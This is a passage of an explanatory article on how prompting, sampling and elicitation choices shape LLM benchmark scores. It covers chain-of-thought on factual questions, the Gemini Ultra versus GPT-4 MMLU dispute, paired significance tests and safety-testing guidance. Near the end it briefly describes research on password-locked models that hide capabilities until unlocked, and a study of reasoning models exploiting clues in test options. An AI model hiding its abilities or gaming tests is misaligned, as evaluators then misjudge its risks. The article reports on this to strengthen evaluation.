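| EntityQuestions | 71.1 | 32.2 |

Hard questions could produce both false facts and wrong answers, which would exaggerate the difference, so the team also compared different attempts at the same question. Attempts with false facts still did worse, but by a smaller margin. The false facts may not have caused the wrong answers, since both could come from the same weak memory and the team didn't test for causation by inserting false facts. But a causal effect is plausible, because GPT-4 also built on its own false claims in the snowballing tests.

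Keeping only reasoning whose facts were all true would raise expected accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. Checking the facts requires a search engine, so the system would no longer be fully closed-book.

### Some reasoning helps, but more seldom does

The title of *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) seems to contradict all this. In the study, 14 reasoning models answered closed-book questions with different amounts of reasoning. For most models, longer reasoning didn't consistently raise accuracy. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at the highest setting as at the lowest, but its scores barely changed.

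The results conflict mostly because the studies start from different amounts of reasoning. The paper's main experiments compare some reasoning with more, while the 2026 studies compare none with some. An appendix to the paper also compares none with some, and there reasoning often helps. The table shows results on 800 SimpleQA questions, first with reasoning off or at its minimum and then with a small amount. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's shares of right and wrong answers.

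| Model | Right, of all questions (%) | Attempted (%) | Right, of those attempted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1 → 41.4 | 44.6 → 56.3 | 45 → 74 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0 → 22.1 | 97.4 → 62.7 | 15 → 35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6 → 22.4 | 41.7 → 70.5 | 30 → 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0 → 25.9 | 60.5 → 72.2 | 38 → 36 |
| Qwen3 14B | 4.0 → 3.4 | 52.6 → 36.5 | 8 → 9 |

GPT-5's accuracy doubled, and it was right far more often when it answered. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 9.8 points almost entirely by attempting more questions. The prompt for both models asked for an answer only if the model was sure, so a change in willingness to answer can look like better fact recall.

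Longer reasoning can also lead a model to give a confident wrong answer to a question it would otherwise have declined. When gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, reasoned for longer on SimpleQA, 95% of its new wrong answers were to questions it had previously declined to answer. In one case, it began with a date it described as only "maybe" right, made up supporting details, and then expressed fair confidence in the date.

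Zhao and colleagues also derive a limit on what reasoning can do. Suppose a question has $m$ equally likely answers and $I$ is the amount of information about the right one in the trained model. However long the model reasons, if it has no outside source then

$$P(\text{wrong}) \ge 1 - \frac{I + \log 2}{\log m}$$

With 1,000 possible answers and no stored information, the model will be wrong at least 90% of the time. Reasoning can help only if the model has the information and isn't using it. The WikiProfile results fit this, since reasoning recovered 40 to 65% of the missed facts that models had stored but at most about 20% of those they hadn't.

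Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, scored four reasoning models with reasoning suppressed, with their default reasoning, and with "think step-by-step" added to the prompt for a little more reasoning. A second model extracted one answer from each response, and the response counted as correct if that answer contained a reference answer. The table shows the scores in that order, in per cent. There is no score for GPT-5.2 without reasoning.

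| Model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 45.2 → 60.1 → 61.2 | 24.6 → 30.7 → 32.0 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 41.4 → 55.1 → 56.1 | 23.1 → 28.0 → 28.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 11.8 → 12.7 → 12.8 | 6.8 → 7.4 → 7.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | – → 90.8 → 91.5 | – → 57.0 → 58.1 |

Default reasoning added an average of 6.9 points, and the cue added another 0.8. Ma and Hewitt conclude that these models don't reason as well as they could about facts, perhaps because their training focused on mathematics and code. On a mathematics benchmark, the cue lowered the scores of three of the models, though GPT-5.2 gained 1.2 points there too.

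Training on trivia questions helped much more than the cue. After GPT-OSS-20B was trained on TriviaQA with a reward for right answers, its score there rose from 60.1% to 70.0%. Exact match rose more, from 36.5% to 63.6%, which means much of that gain came from giving answers in the expected form. The score on Natural Questions, which weren't part of the training, rose by 4.2 points.

### Why earlier comparisons found smaller gains

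One possible explanation is that models trained to reason do so better than models that only follow a CoT prompt. WikiProfile offers some support for this. In the models trained to reason, reasoning made right answers more consistent across the eight tries. In three Gemma 3 models, a CoT prompt made at least one right answer more likely but consistently right answers less likely. GPT-4.1 was in between, with modest gains on both. But the models also differ in many other ways, so training may not be the cause.

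*Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues, 2025) made a closer comparison, using eight pairs of an ordinary model and a related reasoning model. One test was PopQA, a set of open questions about single facts, many of them rare. The models gave only an answer, gave an answer with an explanation, or followed instructions to recall related entities and facts before answering. The table gives percentage accuracy for three of the pairs, based on the most common of three answers.

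| Pair | Type | Answer only | With explanation | Related facts first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | Ordinary | 25.2 | 28.8 | 31.0 |
| | Reasoning | 38.6 | 38.0 | 37.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | Ordinary | 43.0 | 50.5 | 56.9 |
| | Reasoning | 51.3 | 55.7 | 56.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Ordinary | 50.7 | 57.3 | 64.9 |
| | Reasoning | 59.7 | 70.0 | 68.2 |

All eight ordinary models did better with an explanation than with the answer-only prompt, by an average of 5.5 points. They did better still when they recalled related facts first, averaging 9.7 points above the answer-only prompt. With the recall prompt, six of them beat their reasoning counterparts' answer-only scores. Models can therefore improve at fact recall without being trained to reason, and "think step by step" may be a poor instruction for this purpose.

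Training does seem to help, though. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on obscure facts it couldn't produce, using reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers. They then tested it on well-known facts of other kinds that it had also failed to produce. It got 10.1% of them right, compared with 1.0% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same data.

Counting the best of many samples may explain part of the large gains, but not all of them, because GPT-5 and the models in Ma and Hewitt's tests also gained when they answered only once. Zhao and colleagues found that a majority vote over 15 answers raised GPT-5 mini's SimpleQA accuracy by only about 1 point. A right answer that appears in 5 of 100 samples counts towards pass@k but would lose almost any vote.

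Question format is the explanation with the least direct evidence. Most of the earlier comparisons used multiple choice, where the options may help the model recall the fact and leave less for reasoning to add. The WikiProfile results on reversed questions make this plausible. But options can also make reasoning more useful. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025), a comparison of 27 models on 15 benchmarks, found that large models did much better when they could reason after seeing the options than when they had to answer freely, because they used clues in the options. These studies don't show which effect is larger for single facts.

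Zhang and colleagues' multiple-choice results suggest that answer format doesn't determine whether reasoning helps. On MedConceptsQA, which tests the meaning of medical codes, explanations raised the ordinary models' scores by 4.3 points on average, close to the 5.5-point gain on PopQA. But the two tests cover different facts, and guessing raises scores only on the multiple-choice one. Giving GPT-4.1 the WikiProfile questions in both formats, with and without CoT, and comparing the gains fact by fact would test the effect of format more cleanly.

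## Gemini Ultra against GPT-4 on MMLU: two models, two prompts

If two models answer the same questions under different prompts, the gap between their scores reflects differences in both the models and the prompts. A well-known example is Google's comparison of Gemini Ultra with GPT-4. Google announced Gemini Ultra, its largest model at the time, on 6 December 2023. In *Introducing Gemini*, Pichai and Hassabis (2023) reported that it scored 90.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, and called it the first model to outperform human experts on that test. On its product page, Google put this score next to GPT-4's 86.4%.

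The two scores came from different methods. For Gemini Ultra, Google sampled 32 chains of thought per question and combined them. GPT-4's score came from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), where the prompt had five exemplars and the model answered directly with a letter.

### Both models under both prompts

Google's *Gemini* (2023), the technical report on the new models, gives all four scores (accuracy in per cent):

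| Prompt | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five exemplars, direct answers | 83.7 | 86.4 | GPT-4 by 2.7 |
| 32 chains of thought, combined | 90.0 | 87.3 | Gemini Ultra by 2.7 |

The leader changes with the prompt, so neither row alone is enough to rank the models. The change is unlikely to be due to which questions happened to be chosen. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so the difference between two scores has a standard error of only about 0.4 points if the scores are independent.

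The announcement's comparison takes one score from each row. Its 3.6-point gap splits like this:

$$90.0 - 86.4 = \underbrace{(90.0 - 83.7)}_{\text{change of prompt: } +6.3} + \underbrace{(83.7 - 86.4)}_{\text{change of model: } -2.7}$$

Changing the prompt on GPT-4 first gives a different split, with 0.9 points from the prompt and 2.7 from the model. Gemini Ultra is the better model in this split and GPT-4 is in the other, because the new prompt raised Gemini Ultra's score by seven times as much as GPT-4's.

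The two scores in the GPT-4 column also come from different versions of the model. OpenAI measured 86.4% on GPT-4-base, and Google measured 87.3% on the released model through OpenAI's API in November 2023. The 0.9-point gain may therefore understate how much the chains of thought helped.

### How uncertainty-routed chain-of-thought works

Google calls its way of combining the 32 answers uncertainty-routed chain-of-thought. It works as follows for each question:

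1. The model writes 32 chains of thought, each ending in an answer. Random sampling makes the chains differ.
2. A program finds the most common answer and the share of chains that reached it.
3. If the share is above a set threshold, that answer is final.
4. Otherwise, the program ignores the chains and uses the model's greedy answer, the one it considers most likely when it answers directly.

In symbols, if $m$ of $k$ chains give the most common answer and $\tau$ is the threshold, then

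$$\text{final answer} = \begin{cases} \text{most common answer} & \text{if } m/k > \tau \\ \text{greedy answer} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With a threshold of 60%, for example, B is the final answer if 24 of the 32 chains (75%) choose it. If only 14 (44%) choose B, the greedy answer is used instead, even if it is C. Google chose the threshold separately for each model, using validation questions that are not part of the test.

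The idea is that when a model's chains disagree, their vote may be worse than its direct answer. An appendix to the original version of Google's *Gemini* tests this on both models, with Google running GPT-4 itself (accuracy in per cent):

| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy answer, no written reasoning | 84.0 | 84.2 |
| Vote over 32 chains of thought | 85.0 | 87.3 |
| Uncertainty-routed, 32 chains | 90.0 | 87.3 |

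One method gives a tie, another a 2.3-point lead for GPT-4, and the third a 2.7-point lead for Gemini Ultra. Google could have published any of these rows as a comparison under equal conditions.

The scores also show that reasoning helped Gemini Ultra on questions where its chains agreed and hurt it where they disagreed. The routed method and the plain vote can differ only where the chains disagree, so the routed method's 5.0-point lead means that direct (greedy) answers got about 700 more of those questions right than the vote did. The routed method and direct answers can differ only where the chains agree, and on those questions the vote added 6.0 points. The plain vote therefore gained only 1 point over direct answers overall.

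For GPT-4, voting across chains of thought raised the score by 3.1 points, and routing added nothing. Either agreement among the chains seldom fell below the threshold, or GPT-4's direct answers were no more accurate than the vote when it did. Google designed the method, so it may suit Gemini better than one designed around GPT-4 would.

Some of these gains probably come from mathematics rather than factual knowledge, as they did when Sprague and colleagues tested GPT-4o on MMLU.

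### What Google disclosed

Google disclosed the difference. Its technical report describes both methods and gives both models' scores under each, and the appendix states that Gemini Ultra benefits more from routing. Pichai and Hassabis wrote that a "new benchmark approach" had significantly improved on the model's first impression. The product page labelled GPT-4's score as five-shot and noted that the prompting techniques differed.

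That note doesn't include GPT-4's lead when both models had five exemplars. Readers had to find this in the technical report.

Whether Gemini Ultra outperforms human experts also depends on the prompt. "Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding" estimates expert performance at 89.8%. Gemini Ultra's exact score was 90.04%, a lead of about 34 questions and roughly one standard error. With five exemplars and direct answers, it scored 6.1 points below the expert estimate.

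### Microsoft's reply

On 12 December, six days after the announcement, Microsoft published higher scores for GPT-4. Its researchers started from Medprompt, the method that picks exemplars similar to each question and takes a vote over several runs. Microsoft said the work took only a couple of days, including tests on other benchmarks from Google's report.

| Method | GPT-4 on MMLU (%) |
|---|---|
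| Medprompt, 5 runs | 89.10 |
| Medprompt, 20 runs | 89.56 |
| Medprompt+ | 90.10 |

Medprompt+ combines Medprompt's answers with answers from a simpler prompt. GPT-4 helps determine how to combine them, using the probabilities it assigned to the candidate answers. Microsoft acknowledges that Google had also combined complex and simple prompts. At the time, OpenAI's API didn't give the public access to these probabilities, so outside researchers couldn't fully reproduce the result.

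GPT-4's 90.10%, which Microsoft called a record, is 0.06 points above Gemini Ultra's score. The gap is about eight questions, far too few to tell which model is better. The result does show that GPT-4 can score higher than it did with Google's 32-chain method.

Microsoft's chart makes the gain from prompting hard to measure. It lists GPT-4 Turbo's five-exemplar score as 86.4%, the same figure OpenAI reported in March for the original base model, so Microsoft probably reused it. If so, the apparent 3.7-point gain also includes the effect of changing models.

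### GPT-4 under a standard prompt

Mai and Liang (2024) wrote in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* that Google's blog post was "not a controlled comparison". They tested 25 models with HELM, Stanford's open-source testing software. Every model got the same five exemplars for each subject and had to write the letter of its answer. The Claude models needed small changes to the prompt.

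The June 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 scored 82.4%, 4.0 points below OpenAI's figure. Both tests used five exemplars and direct answers, but the prompts and models may have differed. Mai and Liang point out that OpenAI used an internal version that outsiders couldn't test.

It isn't clear how much of the gap comes from comparing a base model with a released one. OpenAI found that the base and released versions of GPT-4 did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions, but Nori and colleagues found that the base model did better on medical licensing questions.

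All eight closed models in the comparison, including GPT-4, scored below their developers' figures, by an average of 3.1 points, while the 17 open models scored an average of 0.5 points above their developers' figures. Developers of closed models may have chosen prompts that suited their models, or tested versions they never released. The standard prompt may also put chat models at a disadvantage. Claude 3, for example, answered in full sentences until Mai and Liang told it to give only a letter.

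Gemini Ultra wasn't among the 25 models, so these results can't show whether it or GPT-4 scores higher on MMLU. The smaller Gemini Pro was included, and its reported scores differ even though everyone used five exemplars. Google reported 71.8%, Mai and Liang measured 70.0%, and another team they cite got 65.2%.

The software used to run MMLU can also affect scores. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes several such programs and reports that one of them gave Meta's LLaMA models significantly different scores from those in Meta's paper.

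### OpenAI's move to zero-shot CoT

Five exemplars became the usual MMLU prompt when researchers mostly tested base models. RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* explains that a base model can't handle a question well without examples of the pattern to continue. A model trained to follow instructions can be told what to do.

OpenAI's *simple-evals*, the public code behind its later scores, uses zero-shot CoT with simple instructions as its standard prompt. OpenAI considers this closer to how people actually use the models, and describes few-shot prompts as a carryover from base models and from models that were worse at following instructions. According to an early copy of the project's description on Ecosyste.ms, OpenAI switched to this method starting with the April 2024 snapshot of GPT-4 Turbo.

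The table collects the scores for GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. It leaves out Google's plain vote and the shorter Medprompt runs.

| Version | Tester | Prompt | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, base model | OpenAI | Five exemplars, direct | 86.4 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | Mai and Liang | Five exemplars, direct | 82.4 |
| GPT-4 through the API, November 2023 | Google | Greedy, direct | 84.2 |
| GPT-4 through the API, November 2023 | Google | Uncertainty-routed, 32 chains | 87.3 |
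| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | OpenAI | Zero-shot CoT | 84.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | Microsoft | Medprompt+ | 90.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | OpenAI | Zero-shot CoT | 86.7 |

The two scores for the November version of GPT-4 Turbo give a better estimate of what elaborate prompting added, because the model is the same. Medprompt+ scored 5.4 points higher than zero-shot CoT, though different teams ran the two tests. That difference is twice the gap between Gemini Ultra and GPT-4 in either row of Google's comparison.

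*ChatGLM* (2024), a paper on a family of Chinese models, lists scores from the old and new methods in the same column, with 86.4% for GPT-4 and 84.7% for the November GPT-4 Turbo. The gap doesn't show that the newer model was worse, because the first score comes from a base model with exemplars and the second from a chat model without them.

OpenAI's table also compares scores from different prompts, this time to Gemini's disadvantage. It lists Gemini Ultra at 83.7%, the score with five exemplars and direct answers, alongside GPT-4 Turbo's 86.7% with zero-shot CoT. Gemini's prompt is listed as "unknown", which serves as a warning to readers, although Google had stated the prompt.

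Later models reached the same level without elaborate prompting. GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% with OpenAI's zero-shot CoT prompt, slightly above Gemini Ultra's score with 32 chains per question. The reasoning model o3 scored 93.3% at its highest setting.

### Grok 3 against o3-mini

A dispute in February 2025 involved the same kind of mismatch. The company xAI reported that its new Grok 3 models beat OpenAI's o3-mini-high on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* (2025) explains that xAI's highest scores came from a vote over 64 answers to each problem, a method known as cons@64. The o3-mini-high score used for comparison didn't involve such a vote.

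| Model | One answer (%) | Vote over 64 answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3 | 93.3 |
| Grok 3 mini | 82.0 | 90.8 |
| o3-mini-high | 86.6 | – |

Grok 3 was 6.7 points ahead of o3-mini-high with the vote, but 9.3 points behind with one answer each. Each AIME paper has only 15 problems, so even gaps of this size represent very few problems.

This case tests mathematics rather than factual knowledge, and the models were compared using different numbers of samples rather than differently worded prompts. There was no score for o3-mini-high with the same vote, whereas Google had reported an equivalent score for GPT-4.

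Tech Edition (2025) reports that Igor Babuschkin of xAI responded by accusing OpenAI of also publishing misleading comparisons, though OpenAI's were mostly between its own models. An independent researcher then compiled a chart with cons@64 scores for nearly every model.

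## How to report a prompting gain

A higher score can support several different claims, depending on what the tester held constant.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| This prompt scores higher on this model | The same snapshot answers the same questions under both prompts, one method scores all the answers, and the gain is large compared with its standard error |
| This model can do at least this much | One score under a fully described prompt, on questions that nobody used to develop it, with checks for guessing and memorised answers |
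| This model is more capable than that one | Both models get the same prompts, or the same effort to find good ones, and the ranking doesn't depend on which prompt the tester picks |

Elicitation is everything a tester does to draw a performance out of a fixed model, including the prompt, the number of samples and any tools. A model's capability is then the best it can do with a stated set of methods:

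$$\text{capability of } M \text{ under } E = \max_{e \in E} S(M,e)$$

Here $E$ might be all closed-book prompts that use at most 32 calls per question, and $S(M,e)$ is the score of model $M$ with method $e$. Apart from sampling error, any single score is a lower bound on what the model can score. GPT-4's 78.9% on MedQA with a zero-shot prompt didn't rule out a higher score with another method, and it scored 90.2% with Medprompt.

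Lower bounds on two models' maximum scores aren't enough to rank the models. If one model can score at least 90% and another at least 86%, the second may still have the higher maximum.

### A paired test for one prompt against another

Suppose GPT-4 answers 200 questions with an old prompt and a new one. The new prompt corrects 18 wrong answers and breaks 12 right ones, so accuracy rises by 6/200, or 3 points. To find out how uncertain that gain is, score each question by its change: +1 for the 18, −1 for the 12 and 0 for the other 170. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of the average change as

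$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Var}(d)}{n}}$$

where $d$ is the change on a question and $n$ the number of questions. With $c$ corrected and $b$ broken answers, this comes to

$$SE_{\text{paired}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{c+b}{n} - \left(\frac{c-b}{n}\right)^2\right]} = \sqrt{\frac{0.15 - 0.0009}{200}} \approx 0.027$$

or 2.7 points. The 95% confidence interval is the gain plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which runs from a loss of 2.4 points to a gain of 8.4. Another way to see the problem is to suppose that the new prompt makes no difference, so that each of the 30 changed answers was equally likely to go either way. A split at least as uneven as 18 to 12 would then turn up about 36% of the time.

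Without the individual answers, a reader has to treat the two scores as independent. If accuracy went from 70% to 73%, the standard error of the gain would be 4.5 points instead of 2.7. Pairing the answers by question removes the noise from some questions being hard under both prompts. Course notes from the University of Edinburgh give an extreme case, in which one model's error is smaller by the same amount on each of 1,000 test cases. That model is clearly better, even if the error bars on the two averages overlap.

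With this many changed answers, a test would need about 1,300 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point gain at the usual 5% threshold. Miller gets 969 for an example where the differences vary slightly less. MHQA's larger test can detect smaller changes. Based on its counts of corrected and broken answers, GPT-4o's 1.3-point loss has a standard error of 0.6 points and just passes the threshold, while GPT-3.5's 0.7-point loss has a standard error of 0.9 points and doesn't.

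Related questions provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. If a benchmark asks ten questions about each fact, a model that has never learned the fact may miss all ten. Calculating the standard error over groups of related questions corrects for this. On DROP, a reading benchmark with many questions per passage, Miller found that this raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

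Asking each question several times and averaging the results also makes a score more precise. In Miller's example, with questions spread evenly from very hard to very easy, two answers per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half. Setting the temperature to zero makes a single run repeatable, but in a similar example the score is no more precise than one from a single run at ordinary temperature, because each question then counts as fully right or fully wrong.

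### A drop measured on 20 questions

In *LLMs for Knowledge Graph Construction and Reasoning*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4's score on MetaQA, a set of questions about films, fell from 63.8% with no exemplars to 56.0% with one. They attribute the drop to an "alignment tax", the idea that training a model to suit human preferences weakens its ability to learn from examples in the prompt.

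But they used only 20 questions from each dataset, so 7.8 points is about a question and a half. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of the difference could be as much as 15 points, so there may be no real drop. GPT-4's score didn't drop on FreebaseQA, the other factual dataset, where it answered 19 of 20 questions correctly (95.0%) under both prompts.

The team also used only one randomly chosen exemplar, so even a paired test on thousands of questions would measure only that exemplar's effect. A claim about one-shot prompting in general requires testing several exemplars and reporting how much the results vary between them.

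### A minimum report

Most of the misreadings in this subject come from missing details, so a useful report can be short if it includes the right ones.

| What to report | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Scores for all four prompts | Crediting written reasoning with a gain that came from exemplars |
| The exact text, including the exemplars, their order and who wrote their explanations | Treating one prompt's result as true of every prompt with the same name |
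| The snapshot and the dates of the test | Mistaking a change of model for an effect of the prompt |
| Temperature, token limit, reasoning setting and number of samples | Comparing a single answer with a vote, or blaming reasoning when the model ran out of tokens |
| How the program extracts answers, and the share it can't read under each prompt | Mistaking a formatting problem for ignorance |
| Model calls and tokens per question | Mistaking extra computation for better wording |
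| How many prompts the team tried, and on which questions | Presenting the luckiest of many prompts as a typical one |
| The score on questions that nobody used to choose the prompt | Rewarding a prompt that suits only the practice questions |
| Corrected and broken answers for each question type | Hiding a loss on one type behind a gain on another |

A report should list the extraction failure rate separately because failed extractions can account for most of a large gain, as they probably did for GPT-4o mini on ARC Challenge.

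A tester can check whether a gain comes from the new prompt's wording or its extra calls by running the old prompt the same number of times and taking a vote among the answers. If the gain disappears, the extra calls produced it.

A report should also include every individual answer, so that anyone can run a paired test or rescore the answers with a better program. For GPT-4, reusing published answers is often the only option left, since OpenAI has shut down both original snapshots.

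*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends much the same. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU, wrote it for outside testers. The Network asks them to keep full logs of inputs and outputs, along with the model version, the prompt templates and the version of the test code. It also asks them to name the company that served the model, because two companies can run the same model with materially different results. For instance, one may store the model's parameters less precisely to save money, or accept only shorter inputs. Some variation remains even at temperature zero because of how providers batch requests.

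### Choosing the prompt on other questions

Searching for a good prompt can produce gains by luck. If ten prompts are equally good and the difference between any two has a standard error of 2.7 points, as in the 200-question example, the highest-scoring prompt will on average score about 3 points above the mean of the ten. A team that reports only that prompt will report a gain that is due to chance.

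A prompt will probably score lower on new questions than on the ones used to tune it, so Medprompt's designers set aside a fifth of their questions until they had finished. The International Network calls tuning and testing on the same questions one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests splitting a benchmark into three separate parts, with a handful of questions for exploration, 70 to 80% for tuning the prompt, and 20 to 30% for the final score.

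Those shares don't suit small benchmarks. A quarter of 200 questions is 50, and if answers change at the same rate, a gain measured on 50 questions has a standard error of about 5.5 points. According to the guidance, the percentages are a rule of thumb, and the number of questions in each part matters more. A team with only 200 questions would do better to tune the prompt on a different set and keep all 200 for the test.

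A team can also register its prompts and main comparison before running an evaluation, so that nobody can quietly swap them for ones that turned out better. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a protocol for registering evaluations in advance, as researchers in other fields do with experiments.

### How much the wording matters

The way a prompt is written can affect accuracy even when its meaning doesn't change. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only the formatting of few-shot prompts, such as spacing, capital letters and the punctuation between fields. The largest difference in accuracy between two formats was 76 points, for Llama 2 13B, but the median spread across their tests was about 7.5 points. The sensitivity remained with larger models, more exemplars and instruction tuning.

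Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, tested 20 models on 39 tasks and found that paraphrasing the instructions changed both the models' scores and their ranking. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) describes a similar study of 11 classification tasks, in which adding a space or a polite phrase changed some predictions.

The prompt given to a model judge can have the same effect. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reworded judges' instructions and compared the resulting rankings of the judged models. When the judges graded SQuAD v2 answers for correctness, models changed places in 43.3% of the comparisons between prompts. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.18. On MTBench, a test of conversation, the ranking never changed.

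Oddly, the factual test was the less stable one, perhaps because the models had such similar scores on SQuAD v2 that small changes reordered them. The rankings rest on 100 samples per task, averaged over three separate sets, which isn't enough to separate models a few points apart. Whatever the cause, a tester who rewords the judge's instructions between two runs can no longer compare the runs.

*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) uses two simple measures of sensitivity that any report could include. One is the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across prompts:

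$$\text{sensitivity} = \operatorname{StdDev}(A_1, A_2, \dots, A_k)$$

where $A_j$ is the accuracy under prompt $j$. The other is the average correlation between the model rankings that different prompts produce. Neither shows whether a prompt changed the model's answers or only the program's ability to read them. With the faulty extractor that Cheng and colleagues found, a model can look sensitive to exemplars when the scoring software is at fault.

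### When the model changes and the prompt doesn't

The same prompt can also get a different score from a later version of a model. The best-known evidence is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4. In the first version of the paper, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 had become much less capable.

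Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that every number in the test was prime. They tried composite numbers and found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". On their account, neither version could do the task, and only the default guess had changed. They made a similar objection to a reported fall in working code. The June version had started to put formatting marks around its programs, and the test counted those programs as failures without checking whether the code was correct.

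Chen, Zaharia and Zou later added 500 composite numbers and still found a large drop in GPT-4's accuracy, from 84% in March to 51% in June. They attribute part of the drop to the June version's weaker response to chain-of-thought prompting, which raised the March version's score by about 24 points but had almost no effect on the June version's. The two teams' results for March are hard to reconcile, because a model that always answered "prime" would score only about 50% on the mixed set.

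The June version did better on multi-hop questions, so performance didn't fall on every task. The most important change for someone comparing prompts is that the benefit of chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting differed between two snapshots of a model with the same name. A team that ran its zero-shot test in March and its CoT test in June would have measured the combined effect of changing the prompt and changing the model. Running both prompts on the same dated snapshot in the same week avoids this.

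### One standard prompt, or the best prompt for each model

Testers disagree about whether two models should get the same prompt. A standard prompt lets anyone repeat the test and prevents developers from gaining an advantage by searching longer for wording that suits their own models. Mai and Liang used a standard prompt for MMLU.

No prompt wording is neutral. Sclar and colleagues found that the formats that worked well for one model were only weakly related to those that worked well for another, so whoever picks the standard prompt may pick the winner by accident. The International Network similarly notes that a model's poor result with one prompt is little evidence of what it could do with a suitable one. It recommends always scoring outputs in the same way, but choosing how far to standardise the prompts based on the purpose of the test.

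Giving each model its best prompt also has a problem, because the best prompt found depends on how hard someone searched. Developers know their own models well and have an incentive to keep searching. Google's 32-chain method raised Gemini Ultra's MMLU score seven times as much as it raised GPT-4's.

Mizrahi and colleagues suggest testing each model on a set of prompts and choosing the summary to suit the reader. Here is an invented example:

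| Model | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 81 | 79 | 80 | 81 |
| B | 70 | 72 | 86 | 76 | 86 |

A company that will write one prompt and use it a million times should go by the last column and choose B. A is safer if members of the public will phrase their own questions.

The fairest way to compare models' capabilities is probably to spend equal effort on finding a good prompt for each, instead of giving them all the same prompt. Researchers can try the same number of prompts on each model, using the same practice questions, and then test each model with its best prompt on new questions. This could still favour one model, since the candidate prompts may all be written in a style that suits it. Publishing the standard-prompt scores next to the best-prompt scores would reveal that bias.

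### Why safety testers want strong elicitation

The choice is easier when the question is whether a model is dangerous. If a developer tests whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon and gets a low score, it may release the model with fewer safeguards. If the score was low only because of a weak prompt, users will find better prompts after the release. *The Elicitation Game* notes that people have sometimes drawn out hidden capabilities long after a model came out. It studies this problem using models trained to show an ability only when given a password, so the tester knows what the model can do and can measure how much of that ability each technique recovers.

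Guidelines from METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, divide failures into three groups. A spurious failure has little to do with ability and is easy to fix, as when a model refuses to answer or ignores a simple format. A real failure, such as a lack of knowledge about a subject, has no obvious fix. A tradeoff is a failure whose fix would cause trouble on other tasks.

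The guidelines concern models that carry out long tasks on their own, but their groups also fit factual questions well. A right answer in the wrong format is a spurious failure, while a wrong answer is a real failure if the model never learned the fact. Using written reasoning on an exam that mixes recall with calculation looks like a tradeoff.

METR tells testers to remove every spurious failure, even during the final test, by fixing the fault and rerunning or by counting the attempt as a success. Testers may try to fix real failures only on the practice tasks. At the end, they state that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically. This generous scoring makes sense when the aim is to avoid an underestimate. In a comparison of prompts, it would erase some of the differences the test is meant to measure, unless the report also gives the scores before these corrections. METR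 described its recommendations as informed guesses because nobody had yet run a full evaluation this way.

The UK government's AI Security Institute has a checklist for its own staff, described in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. It calls for a proper baseline, a pilot study, and trying every prompting technique that might help, including chain-of-thought. Researchers also report negative results so that colleagues don't repeat failed experiments.

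Strong elicitation is also part of the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation and minimise the risk of under-elicitation. They must at least match the skill of the people likely to misuse the model, and also test it with the tools it will have in ordinary use, so a bare zero-shot question would seldom be enough. The Commission gained the power to enforce the underlying rules on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

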